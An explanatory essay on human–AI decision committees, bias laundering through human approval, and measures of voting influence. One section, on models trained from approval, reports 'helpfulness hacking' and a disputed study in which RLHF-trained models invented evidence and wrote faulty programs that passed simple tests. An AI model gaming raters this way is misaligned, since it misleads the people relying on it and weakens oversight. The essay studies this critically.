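Suppose the AI and two people vote yes, and three people vote no. The evidence for yes is 9 × 3 × 3 = 81 and the evidence for no is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, so yes is the better answer by 3 to 1. If one of the two people voting yes switches to no, the figures become 27 for yes and 81 for no, and no is better by 3 to 1. This assumes that yes and no were equally likely to begin with, and that each voter is as accurate when the right answer is yes as when it is no.

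### One AI and five people

With these weights, the AI has two votes and each of the five people has one, so an answer needs four of the seven votes to win.

When the AI is right, the committee is also right if at least two people agree with it. The chance of that is 98.4 per cent. When the AI is wrong, at least four of the five people must be right to overturn it:

0.75⁵ + 5 × 0.75⁴ × 0.25 = 0.237 + 0.396 = 0.633

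The AI is right in nine cases out of ten, so the committee's overall accuracy is:

0.9 × 0.984 + 0.1 × 0.633 = 0.949

The committee is therefore right 94.9 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the AI alone and 89.6 per cent for a majority of the five people. It corrects 63 per cent of the AI's errors, but people wrongly overturn the AI in 1.4 per cent of all cases.

Breaking one condition at a time removes much or all of this gain:

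| What changes | AI errors fixed | Committee's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63% | 94.9% |
| People see only a random half of the cases | 32% | 92.5% |
| People are right only half the time on the AI's errors | 19% | 91.0% |
| Each person copies the AI half the time | 7% | 90.6% |
| The AI has six votes instead of two | 0% | 90.0% |

Copying does so much damage because it makes people less accurate when the AI is wrong, which is when the committee needs them. In those cases, a person who copies the AI half the time is right only if they judge for themselves and get the answer right, a chance of 0.5 × 0.75, or 37.5 per cent. The chance that at least four of five people are right is 6.9 per cent. When the AI is right, copying raises each person's accuracy to 87.5 per cent, but the committee would have been right in nearly all of those cases anyway.

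Copying also raises each person's overall accuracy from 75 to 82.5 per cent, so a manager who checked people one by one would see an improvement even though the committee had become less accurate. The vote weights are no longer right either, because the copied votes already include the AI's answer and the AI's own two votes count it again. Dropping those two votes and following the people's majority would raise the committee's accuracy from 90.6 to 91.3 per cent.

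Hiding the AI's answer prevents copying and anchoring, but people can still share its mistakes when the same cases are hard for both. In the third row, people still judge alone and are still right 75 per cent of the time overall, but they are right on only half of the cases the AI gets wrong and on 78 per cent of the rest. That difference alone cuts the share of the AI's errors they fix from 63 to 19 per cent.

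### The hybrid confirmation tree

Asking five people about every case is expensive, and many projects don't know how accurate each voter is. The hybrid confirmation tree, the tiebreaker method from *Beyond AI advice*, avoids both problems. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they disagree, a second person, also working independently, decides. Every final answer therefore matches at least one person's judgment.

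Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, work out how often the result is right when voters err independently. If each person is right with probability h and the AI with probability m:

accuracy = hm + h²(1 − m) + (1 − h)mh

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. In the second, the AI is wrong and both people are right. In the third, the first person is wrong and the second person correctly sides with the AI.

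When people are right 75 per cent of the time and the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, the tree is right 90 per cent of the time, the same as the AI alone. Two people at 75 per cent have the same combined weight as the AI, so siding with them against it gains nothing on average. They fix 56 per cent of the AI's errors but overturn just as many correct answers as the errors they fix. If people were right 80 per cent of the time, the tree would reach 92.8 per cent. If people stayed at 75 per cent and the AI improved to 95, the tree would reach only 91.9 per cent, because people's votes would introduce more errors than they fixed.

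The tree still needs fewer people than a human panel. In the 75 and 90 per cent example, it needs 1.3 people per case on average. A three-person majority vote in which the third person votes only to break a tie needs about 2.4, and is right 84.4 per cent of the time.

Berger and colleagues tested the method on six existing sets of human and AI judgements: two on diagnosing skin cancer, two on forecasting geopolitical events, one on spotting deepfake videos and one on predicting whether defendants would be rearrested. They combined the recorded answers as the tree would have, rather than running it live. It beat a three-person majority on all six sets, by margins from 2.3 percentage points for rearrests to 10.4 for one of the skin cancer sets, and needed 28 to 44 per cent fewer human judgements. It even beat majorities of 15 people. One likely reason is that in five of the six sets, people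 agreed with one another more than with the AI, so another person's vote added less new information than the AI's.

But the AI alone was more accurate than the tree on every set. The tree departs from the AI's answer only when both people reject it, so in these data, pairs who rejected the AI's answer were wrong more often than right. Berger and colleagues chose the AI's cut-off for a "yes" to make the tree as accurate as possible, and the AI alone was still more accurate. The result also held when they chose the cut-off on some cases and tested it on others. An organisation might still accept lower accuracy so that a person approves each decision, but on these tasks it could not justify the human votes as a way to correct errors.

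The cut-off gives an organisation some control over which errors people can correct. In cancer screening, for example, a low cut-off makes the AI label nearly every image suspicious, so only one person has to agree for the system to flag a cancer. With a high cut-off, the AI labels nearly every image harmless, so both people have to disagree with it for the system to flag a cancer. A hospital that fears missed cancers more than false alarms would choose a low cut-off.

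### Does advice catch more errors than a separate vote?

*Beyond AI advice* compares the tree with the more common arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's answer and then decides. It covers ten datasets with 41,809 judgements by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions, checking headlines and detecting fake hotel reviews. The tree was more accurate on all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 overall, although on four the difference could be due to chance. Part of the gain may come simply from using an extra person, which the tree did in 20 to 49 per cent of cases.

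The tree's advantage came entirely from the cases where the AI was right. When it was right, the tree was 10.4 points more accurate than people with advice, and when it was wrong, the tree was 11.9 points less accurate. The AI was right 77 per cent of the time, so the gains outweighed the losses. The difference lay in what happened after a person and the AI disagreed:

| | Second person decides | Same person decides after seeing the AI's answer |
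|---|---|---|
| Sided with the AI when it was right | 71% | 34% |
| Rejected the AI's answer when it was wrong | 47% | 80% |

People who saw the AI's answer mostly kept their own. This made them less accurate overall, but it preserved most of the correct answers they had given when the AI was wrong. In six of the ten datasets, they judged the case before they saw the advice, which may have made them more stubborn than people who see a suggestion first.

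The 47 per cent in the table is the more worrying figure for anyone who relies on independent votes. In those cases one person had already spotted the AI's error, yet a second person working alone repeated it more than half the time. The cases that misled the AI were probably hard for people too, as in the third row of the committee table, so people who vote separately can still make the same mistakes as the AI.

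A project could improve accuracy by reserving its best judges for the disagreements. In the six datasets where the same people judged with and without AI advice, researchers divided them into three groups by their unaided accuracy. Compared with receiving AI advice, the weakest group did 17 points better in a tree where the second judge was a top performer, but about one point worse where the second judge was a weak performer.

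The tree clearly lost only in some extra tests on fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right 51 per cent of the time and the AI 87 per cent. It beat plain advice there by 6.6 points, its largest lead on any dataset, but people who saw the AI's answer together with its accuracy beat the tree by six points. A second opinion from someone who is almost guessing has almost no value, so the optimal formula would give that person a weight close to zero.

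### How flags changed what Wikipedia editors removed

In these datasets, people judged every case the researchers gave them. On Wikipedia, volunteers can't check every edit, so a model helps them choose which ones to check. Any editor can revert a bad edit, restoring the earlier version of the page, and a third editor can undo the revert. This means one person can overturn the model's judgement if they notice the edit.

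TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, studied a tool on 23 language editions of Wikipedia between January 2019 and March 2020. A model scores how likely each edit is to be damaging, and the tool places a coloured flag beside edits that score above set thresholds. Reviewers also see whether the editor has an account and a user page, Wikipedia's version of a profile. Newcomers and people without accounts cause more trouble on average, so reviewers may check them too closely and overlook damage by established editors.

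To isolate the effect of the flag, the researchers compared edits that scored just above a threshold with edits that scored just below it. Such edits are about equally likely to be damaging, so a sudden jump in reverts at the threshold should come from the flag. These are the estimated shares of edits that other users reverted within 48 hours:

| Flag and type of editor | Just below the threshold | Just above it |
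|---|---|---|
| "Maybe damaging", no account | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| "Maybe damaging", with account | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| "Likely damaging", no account | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| "Likely damaging", with account | 15.5% | 44.5% |

The flags reduced the gap between editors with and without accounts from 8.9 to 4.9 points at the lower threshold, and from 18.0 to 5.7 at the higher one, by exposing more edits from people with accounts, whom reviewers had been treating leniently. Using the model made the treatment of the two groups more equal even though the model itself was biased against editors without accounts. Testing the model alone would have suggested that using it would make their treatment less equal.

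However, the same flags widened the gap between account holders with and without user pages. The "maybe damaging" flag raised the revert rate from 5.6 to 18.1 per cent for those without a user page and from 4.0 to 7.4 per cent for those with one, so the gap grew from 1.6 to 10.7 percentage points. TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest that reviewers may not have been unfair to people without user pages before the flags, in which case the flags would have added the model's bias without offsetting any human bias. At the highest threshold, "very likely damaging", the flag had a slightly stronger effect on editors without accounts, but bots that revert edits automatically make that result less reliable.

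More reverts could just mean that people revert whatever is flagged. To check, the researchers counted how often a third editor undid a revert, since undoing it suggests that the original edit was acceptable. For edits by people without accounts, the share of reverts undone fell slightly at the two higher thresholds, from 3.1 to 2.8 per cent and from 3.3 to 2.9 per cent. This is some evidence that the flags helped reviewers choose better which edits to revert, although a third editor who sees the same flag may also be less willing to defend the edit. The researchers found no change for people without user pages.

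Across all editors, people reverted about 6 per cent of edits that scored just under the lowest threshold for flagging and about 17 per cent of nearly identical edits just over it, though they could overturn the model's judgement on either. If a model gives a low score to one kind of damage, reviewers who follow the flags will therefore correct few of those errors.

### Did child-welfare workers correct a risk score?

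The best-known evidence that people can reduce a model's bias comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Since August 2016, staff who handle reports of child neglect have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which families to investigate. It uses records such as past reports, court cases and jail stays to predict the risk that a court will remove a child from home within two years. The staff see a score from 1 to 20, or a warning for the highest-risk families, and make the final decision. The model doesn't use race as an input, but the records it uses can differ by race.

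Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the workers' decisions with what would have happened if the county had investigated every child the tool rated high-risk. Shortly before they presented the paper, the county told them that it used a different dataset, which corrected some errors in how the original one identified children. The researchers repeated the analysis, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, give the corrected shares of children investigated:

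| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |

The main finding held after the correction. The original figures put the racial gap at 20 percentage points for the tool alone and 9 for workers using it. Workers investigated fewer children of both races than the tool would have, but this doesn't fully explain their smaller gap, because the tool would have investigated Black children 36 per cent more often than white children, compared with 16 per cent for the workers.

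A smaller gap doesn't prove that the workers were right about individual families. The original paper found the tool more accurate than the workers, at 51.0 per cent against 46.5. The corrected data reversed the order, with the workers at 50.4 per cent and the tool at 48.4, and the researchers withdrew any claim about which was more accurate. Accuracy is also hard to measure because an investigation can lead to a child's removal, the event the tool is supposed to predict.

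The workers had information that could help them catch errors. A GroupLens (2022) blog post about the study describes a worker who read a family's criminal records only for signs of drug abuse and dismissed a prison term from ten years earlier as irrelevant to the current report.

More direct evidence comes from a technical fault that made the tool show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when its score was wrong. Workers could still consult the family's records and the details of the report, so they could notice when a score didn't fit. This shows that people can sometimes resist a bad suggestion, even with the score in front of them, when they have good evidence of their own.

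A later paper on the racial gap, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), calls the comparison with the tool alone "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the tool to work without people. It compares nearly 80,000 neglect reports from 2010 to 2019, from before and after the tool's introduction. Before the tool, workers were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. Introducing the tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points, or 31 per cent. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan also co-wrote the 2017 report on the tool's development, so they have a stake in how well it works.

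The two findings are compatible because one compares workers who have the tool with the tool alone, and the other compares them with workers who don't have it. Together, they suggest that workers and the tool each reduced a disparity in the other's decisions. How much the tool contributed is less certain, because the corrected data from Stapleton and colleagues show the workers' gap falling by only 0.7 points, from 7.8 to 7.1. However, that analysis covers fewer years and counts children, whereas Rittenhouse and colleagues count reports.

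The studies also point to different sources of improvement. Cheng and colleagues credit the workers' freedom to depart from the score. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the gap fell most among the highest-risk reports, where workers had the least freedom. It fell there by 6.0 points, or 65 per cent. For most of these reports, the county investigates unless a supervisor approves an exception. This rule probably limits workers' biases, but it also makes it harder for them to correct the tool when it overestimates a family's risk. In the years after the tool's introduction, the overall gap partly returned, but the reduction among the highest-risk reports lasted.

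To check whether the gap had narrowed because the county was missing more children in danger, Rittenhouse and colleagues counted reports that workers declined to investigate but that were followed by a child's removal within six months. These fell from 3.0 to 2.7 per cent of reports involving Black children, and from 1.5 to 1.2 per cent of those involving white children. Investigations that found no evidence to support the allegations also fell, by 18 per cent for both groups. These are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes in the county could have contributed.

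A randomised trial elsewhere gives stronger evidence that a score can help people decide. For *Better Together?* (2025), Grimon and Mills gave child-protection workers access to a risk score for some reports and withheld it for others. Access reduced racial disparities in investigations, mainly among low-risk children, and reduced hospital stays for child injuries. Only 4 per cent of the children were Black, so the result on race may not carry over to Allegheny, where about half of reports involve a Black child. Rittenhouse and colleagues think the pattern of results suggests that the score let workers focus more on other details of the allegations.

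## When do human votes launder a model's bias?

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County reduced the racial gap that their risk tool would have produced alone. In other settings, people pass a model's bias on almost unchanged, and the result looks like their own judgement because they made the final choice. Two signs of this laundering are that the bias in the final result is close to the model's own, and that whoever publishes the result presents it as a human judgement.

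Votes launder a model's bias only if both answers are yes. In Allegheny, the first answer is no, because the workers' gap was much smaller than the tool's would have been. If a company openly describes a ranking as computer-generated, the second answer is no, however biased the ranking is. Answering the first question also requires knowing what people would have done without the model. If recruiters already favour graduates of one university as much as the model does, the bias is as much theirs as the model's.

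People usually trace the laundering metaphor to Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist who told a conference panel in June 2016 that machine learning "is like money laundering for bias". In *The Moral Economy of Tech* (2016), the text of that talk on the website Idle Words, he accuses programmers of using machine learning to escape responsibility. As he describes it, people could blame programmers for the results of rules they wrote themselves, but a system that learns from data makes existing inequalities look like the output of neutral mathematics. Willison (2019) quotes a later version aimed at lenders, who could blame an algorithm for discrimination they are forbidden to practice.

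Cegłowski was describing how machines make human bias look respectable, but here people's approval does the same for a model's bias. The same bias can go through both stages. For example, a language model might learn a preference from human-written text and apply it to job applications, and a recruiter might then sign off on the result.

### Approving a biased recommendation

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested that last step with 528 people in the United States. Participants read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified. Two were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. Participants could tell this from names and club memberships. The fifth candidate lacked the qualifications, so the researchers discarded any trial in which someone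 chose him.

Anyone who chose three of the four qualified candidates had to take two from one group and one from the other. This showed which group each choice favoured. Participants first chose without help, then made three more choices with recommendations from a simulated AI. One set was balanced, one moderately biased and one severely biased.

For the moderate bias, the researchers had three real language models rank résumés and copied their average preference for white candidates. Some participants saw this bias and others saw its reverse. The severely biased AI recommended candidates from only one side. The table gives the share of recommendations, and of people's choices, that favoured white candidates:

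| AI's recommendations | AI, high-status jobs | People, high-status jobs | AI, low-status jobs | People, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

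Without the AI, people chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. With moderately biased recommendations, their choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. People resisted severely biased recommendations somewhat, but for high-status jobs they still moved about four fifths of the way from their unaided choices to the AI's.

This meets the first condition for laundering, and a real company would often meet the second. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which only 21 per cent of companies rejected applicants without human review, so the rest could say that a person had looked at every rejection.

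People understandably followed the recommendations, because the qualified candidates were equally good and each recommendation was reasonable on its own. The bias showed only across many decisions, and each participant made just four. People would probably have complied less if one candidate had been clearly best, since they would have had a reason to defend that candidate. The participants were online workers rather than professional recruiters, although those with more hiring experience were not noticeably better at resisting the bias.

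The people who resisted most had said that the AI's recommendations were unimportant to them, but they resisted only one kind of bias. Their choices moved by 4 percentage points on average when a severely biased AI followed the familiar stereotype, favouring white candidates for well-paid jobs and non-white candidates for badly paid ones, but by 49 points when it reversed the stereotype. They may have recognised only the first pattern as prejudice. A model can also favour a turn of phrase or a type of employer, and recruiters would have no stereotype to help them notice that.

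A low opinion of the AI did little to protect participants from its influence either. For high-status jobs, participants who rated its recommendations as poor were still 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates when it recommended only non-white candidates.

Some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link ideas, in this case race and social status. Their later choices followed stereotypes less, by about 13 points in some comparisons, though none of those comparisons was individually statistically significant. People's scores didn't predict their choices, so if the test helped, it may have done so by making them think about stereotypes just before they chose.

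### Bias can get through even when people often disagree with the AI

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tests whether employers can avoid the problem by using experienced staff who don't simply copy the AI. The researchers, working at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

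The applicants in this experiment were 528 members of the public, who added up numbers for five minutes and then played a game in which they decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted how an applicant would perform. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

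Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. A third of them worked alone, a third had the fair AI's grades and a third had the generic AI's. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Yet the AI's gender bias still affected their choices. Professionals who worked alone somewhat favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither gender, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also made them less likely to choose Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

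Human votes can launder a model's bias even when people often reject its advice. Suppose professionals choose between a man and a woman in each of 100 equally suitable pairs. Without the AI, they choose the woman in 54 pairs. The AI recommends the man every time and changes their minds in only 10 pairs, so they now choose 44 women and 56 men. Their 44 rejections of the AI's advice look like independent judgement, but the majority has changed. People's own reasons for choosing vary from pair to pair and partly cancel out, while the AI always favours the man.

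The Joint Research Centre result is therefore a partial case of laundering, because the final bias took its direction from the model but was weaker than the model's own. A manager who only counted how often staff overruled the AI would probably have found nothing wrong.

Despite the warning about discrimination, people followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. They also had a financial reason to follow it, because most would have earned more by accepting all its recommendations. In interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

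People in both experiments had little basis for questioning the AI's advice. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave the models only information that the professionals could also see, and Wilson and colleagues chose résumés of similar quality. The workers in Allegheny, by contrast, could check the tool's score against a family's records. People are more likely to catch a model's bias if they have relevant information that the model lacks, and time to use it.

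### Models that learn what voters approve

Unlike the AI that gave advice in these experiments, many language models learn from people's reactions, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

Reinforcement learning from community feedback, which Li and colleagues proposed for Community Notes, replaces a small group of labellers with the whole range of raters on X. It rewards a high expected iₙ, the part of a note's appeal that viewpoint doesn't explain, so a writer can't earn a high reward by pleasing only one political camp.

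A mistake that both camps make can also raise the reward. If a confident tone impresses left-leaning and right-leaning raters equally, viewpoint explains none of that approval, so it counts towards iₙ along with the approval earned by good evidence, and the reward doesn't separate the two.

Choosing the best of several drafts already has this effect. Suppose a note's approval is the sum of its accuracy and its polish, the two are unrelated, and drafts vary twice as much in polish as in accuracy. If a system writes ten drafts and picks the one with the highest predicted approval, the winner scores 3.44 points above the average draft. Accuracy accounts for 0.69 of those points and polish for 2.75. The chosen note is more accurate than a random draft, but by much less than its approval suggests.

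Training can also change which mistakes the drafts contain. Suppose a model writes 100 notes, of which 20 are wrong. Raters approve all the sound notes and catch 15 of the wrong ones, so 5 wrong notes reach the public. The model then trains on these votes and learns to avoid the kinds of error that raters notice. Of its next 100 notes, only 10 are wrong, but raters catch just 2 of them. The approval rate has risen from 85 to 98 per cent and the model makes half as many mistakes, but the public now sees 8 wrong notes instead of 5.

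This doesn't have to happen. If training removed the visible errors and added no hidden ones, 5 wrong notes would still get through and the public would be no worse off. But the raters would catch nothing, because the only errors left would be ones they miss. A model that learns from their votes tends to keep those errors.

Li and colleagues call the deliberate-looking version of this problem "helpfulness hacking". They expect it to get worse as models become better at assembling solid-looking evidence for almost any claim. They also worry that writers will settle on a bland style that offends nobody, and suggest rewarding some notes for trying a new approach. That could make notes more varied, but it wouldn't help raters spot a false one.

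### What raters of health notes miss

Such a writer can succeed only if raters make mistakes that it can learn to exploit. *Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) looked for such mistakes in 634 health notes that raters on X had approved as Helpful. The study uses notes collected up to early August 2025 and treats them all as written by people, so it tests the raters, not an AI's ability to fool them.

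The researchers put each note through CrowdNotes+, a system with three checks. GPT-4.1 first decided whether the note's sources had anything to do with the post, and then whether the note represented them faithfully. A smaller model, which the researchers had trained for the purpose, judged whether the note helped readers. A note had to pass each check to reach the next:

| Check | Share of approved notes still passing |
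|---|---|
| Relevant sources | 89% |
| Faithful to the sources | 75% |
| Helpful | 73% |

One of the notes that failed was a reply to a post falsely claiming the American Heart Association had warned that 90 per cent of vaccinated people had an irreversible heart condition. The note linked to a page from the association about preventing heart disease, which didn't mention COVID-19 vaccines. In another example, a writer answered a claim that vaccines had caused a rise in cancer by saying that cancer rates had fallen. The source showed a fall in diagnoses during the pandemic, which could happen just because fewer people saw a doctor.

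A note can fail these checks and still be right that the post is false, because the second check compares the note only with its own sources. The figures therefore don't mean that a quarter of approved health notes are wrong. The judgements also came from an AI, GPT-4.1, although two human experts reviewed the 89 notes that had relevant sources but that it had marked as unfaithful to them. The experts sorted the errors into unsupported claims, misread sources and conclusions that went too far.

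Wu and colleagues conclude that raters often mistake fluent writing for accuracy. That is plausible, but the study did not show raters a fluent and a clumsy version of the same note, so it can't separate the effect of style from raters' failure to open the links. Either weakness would reward an AI writer for something other than accuracy. If raters don't check whether a note's sources support it, an AI writer that learns from their votes gains little by checking.

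The same study gives reason to think AI writers can do better when someone does check. OpenAI's o3 model, using the CrowdNotes+ method to find and rank its own evidence, passed all three checks on 92 per cent of posts, compared with 73 per cent for people's approved notes on the same posts. The researchers hadn't trained it to win votes. Human annotators also preferred its notes in 87 of 100 comparisons, but that is weaker evidence if people do confuse fluency with accuracy.

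### An experiment that later researchers could not reproduce

One experiment seemed to show that training on approval can teach a model to mislead people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write computer programs. They had people judge the models' work from before and after the training. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes for each answer, and ten engineering and computer-science students had ten minutes for each program.

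Training raised people's approval of the models' answers by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the set-up, but hardly changed how often the answers were right. In one version of the story task, people accepted 41 per cent of wrong answers before the training and 65 per cent after. The model had learned to invent evidence and to argue consistently for the wrong choice. In the programming task, it wrote faulty programs that still passed the simple tests people used to check them.

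*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems in the experiment's code. During training, the software cut the stories so short that in 86 to 88 per cent of cases the language model couldn't have worked out the answer, so it could only guess and try to sound convincing. The reward model, which stood in for human judges, never saw the story and could only judge how convincing the answer sounded.

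The researchers repeated one of the three set-ups with the full stories, a newer model and instructions to reason step by step. Accuracy on two-choice questions rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas the original model had stayed at about 50. The size of the original effect is therefore no longer a good guide to what normal training does. But the researchers did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the models for the other two set-ups, so their work doesn't prove that the effect was absent everywhere.

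Wen defended the missing text by arguing that human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other ways to check an argument, which the reward model lacked. The disagreement is useful because many real voters are somewhere between those judges and the reward model. Someone who rates a Community Note without opening its sources is in much the same position as a judge who hasn't read the story.

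Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for feedback from users has already led some commercial systems to mislead those users, but they distinguish this from feedback by annotators. Ratings on Community Notes come from users, so they are closer to the worrying case. The two versions of the story experiment suggest a remedy. When the judge could see the story, the model gained most by being right, so a platform that makes sources quick to check could improve both the votes and the models that learn from them.

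### When a score is legally the decision

European law has dealt with a similar problem. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. An organisation could try to avoid this rule by having a person approve whatever the software recommends.

The EU Court of Justice limited that option in December 2023, in Case C-634/21. A lender had refused someone a loan based on information from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. The applicant asked how SCHUFA calculated the credit score. SCHUFA declined to give details and argued that it had only supplied a number, while the lender had made the decision. The German court that referred the case observed that a bank almost always refuses a loan when the score is too low.

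The Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the applicant might have had nobody to question, because SCHUFA, which produced the score, would not have made a decision, and the lender would not have known how the score came about.

The court looked at how much the score influenced the decision in practice, while SCHUFA had pointed to its formal weight. The ruling is broader than the test for laundering because it applies whether or not the score is biased. It is also narrower, because it covers only decisions with a serious effect on a person, such as a refused loan, and would not normally cover the ranking of a news story or a note on X.

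The court did not say how much reliance counts as drawing "strongly" on a score. People in the résumé experiment matched the moderately biased AI almost perfectly, so their reliance would likely count. The professionals in Italy and Germany followed the AI only slightly more than half the time, so theirs probably would not, yet the AI reversed the direction of their gender bias. A rule based on how closely people follow a model can miss a weak influence that always pushes the same way. Laws against discrimination may still apply to the outcome, but an applicant would first have to notice the pattern.

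Later developments have mostly concerned the rules that apply once a decision counts as automated. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that people can demand an understandable explanation of how the system used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed making it easier for companies to justify automated decisions that they need for a contract, even where a person could have made them. The proposal would change when automated decisions are lawful, but a score could still count as one.

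### What votes can add when they rarely change the result

A low rejection rate can be a sign that voters have a lot of influence, because the possibility of a veto can affect which options they are offered. For example, X's Community Writer discards drafts that it predicts raters will reject, so some bad notes never reach them. Without the raters, those notes might be published.

A low rejection rate can mean that the model makes few errors or that it has learned which errors voters miss. The rate is the same in both cases, so someone has to check a sample of the approved items by other means. For Community Notes, experts could read the sources behind a random selection of displayed notes.

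Human approval can also make someone answerable for a decision. Despite their results, Wilson and colleagues want to keep people in hiring for this reason, and because people can adapt to unusual cases and make moral judgements. *Better Together?*, a 2025 law article on the EU's AI Act (unrelated to the child-protection trial of that name), distinguishes two benefits of human oversight. It can reduce bias and error, and it can serve accountability by giving the task to identifiable people. The second benefit doesn't depend on how often those people overrule the AI.

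But holding people accountable does little good if they had no realistic chance of spotting the problem. A recruiter who sees four sets of résumés can't discover a bias that appears only over hundreds, and blaming that recruiter would protect the company that built or bought the model. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Aylin Caliskan, one of the experiment's authors, objects to placing all the responsibility on the people who use AI, since its developers know the risks. The researchers also argue in Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* that simply requiring a human in the loop is not enough.

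TechDispatch's *Human Oversight* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor, lists assumptions behind such rules that often turn out to be wrong, including that overseers know what to do, are able to do it and have suitable intentions. The interviews at the Joint Research Centre support this. The professionals there had no clear guidance on when to override an AI, received no feedback on whether their decisions had been good, and saw their job as representing their employer. To hold such people responsible, an organisation would first have to give them the time, information and authority to refuse.

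The third benefit is consent. Li and colleagues argue that Community Notes is legitimate because a varied group of people approves each note, whoever wrote it. This argument is reasonable even when the raters would have accepted almost any competent draft. People may prefer a rule they can reject to one a company imposes, just as they may value a referendum that confirms what the government wanted.

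But people consent only to what they know they are approving. Raters who approve a series of accurate notes haven't agreed to a selection that mostly corrects one party, because nobody asked them about the selection. The same applies to a hiring manager who sees only an AI's shortlist, or to annotators whose approved labels later become the "ground truth". Publishing the overall pattern, with totals by party or by group of applicants, would let people approve or reject the pattern too.

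All three benefits are reasons to accept a decision, but they don't show that it is unbiased. An employer could disclose that a model ranked the applicants, and that a manager spent a minute on each, could reject any of them, and followed the ranking 95 per cent of the time. Applicants would then know whom to question and about what. If the employer says only that an experienced manager chose every candidate, it hides the model's part in the result.

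## How can each side's influence be measured?

An employer who reports following an AI's ranking 95 per cent of the time has measured agreement rather than influence. The employer might defer to the AI, or might have picked the same people without it. Several methods can tell these cases apart, but they can give very different answers for the same system.

### How often is each voter decisive?

The simplest measure, usually called the Banzhaf index, needs only the voting rules. A voter is decisive if changing that one vote would change the result. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (2022) defines the index as the share of all possible voting patterns in which the voter is decisive. Lionel Penrose proposed the measure in 1946, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965.

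In the committee used earlier to show how votes correct errors, the AI has two votes, five people have one each, and an answer needs four of the seven votes to win. The five people can vote yes or no in 2⁵ = 32 ways. The AI is decisive when two or three of them vote yes, because yes then wins with the AI's support and loses without it. There are 10 ways to pick two people out of five and 10 ways to pick three, so the AI is decisive in 20 of the 32 cases.

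A person is decisive when the AI and the other four people together cast exactly three yes votes. This happens in 8 of the 32 ways they can vote. In four of these, the AI and one other person vote yes. In the other four, the AI votes no and three of the other people vote yes.

The index is 62.5 per cent for the AI and 25 per cent for each person, so the AI's index is two and a half times a person's, although it has only twice as many votes.

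The answer also depends on whether people count as individuals or as a group. If all five changed their votes at once, the result would change in only 12 of the 32 cases, those in which at least four of them agree. In the other 20, they are split three to two, and the AI's answer wins before and after the change. People hold five of the seven votes and would win every time if they agreed in advance to vote together. But their votes often cancel out, so by this count they have less influence as a group than the AI does.

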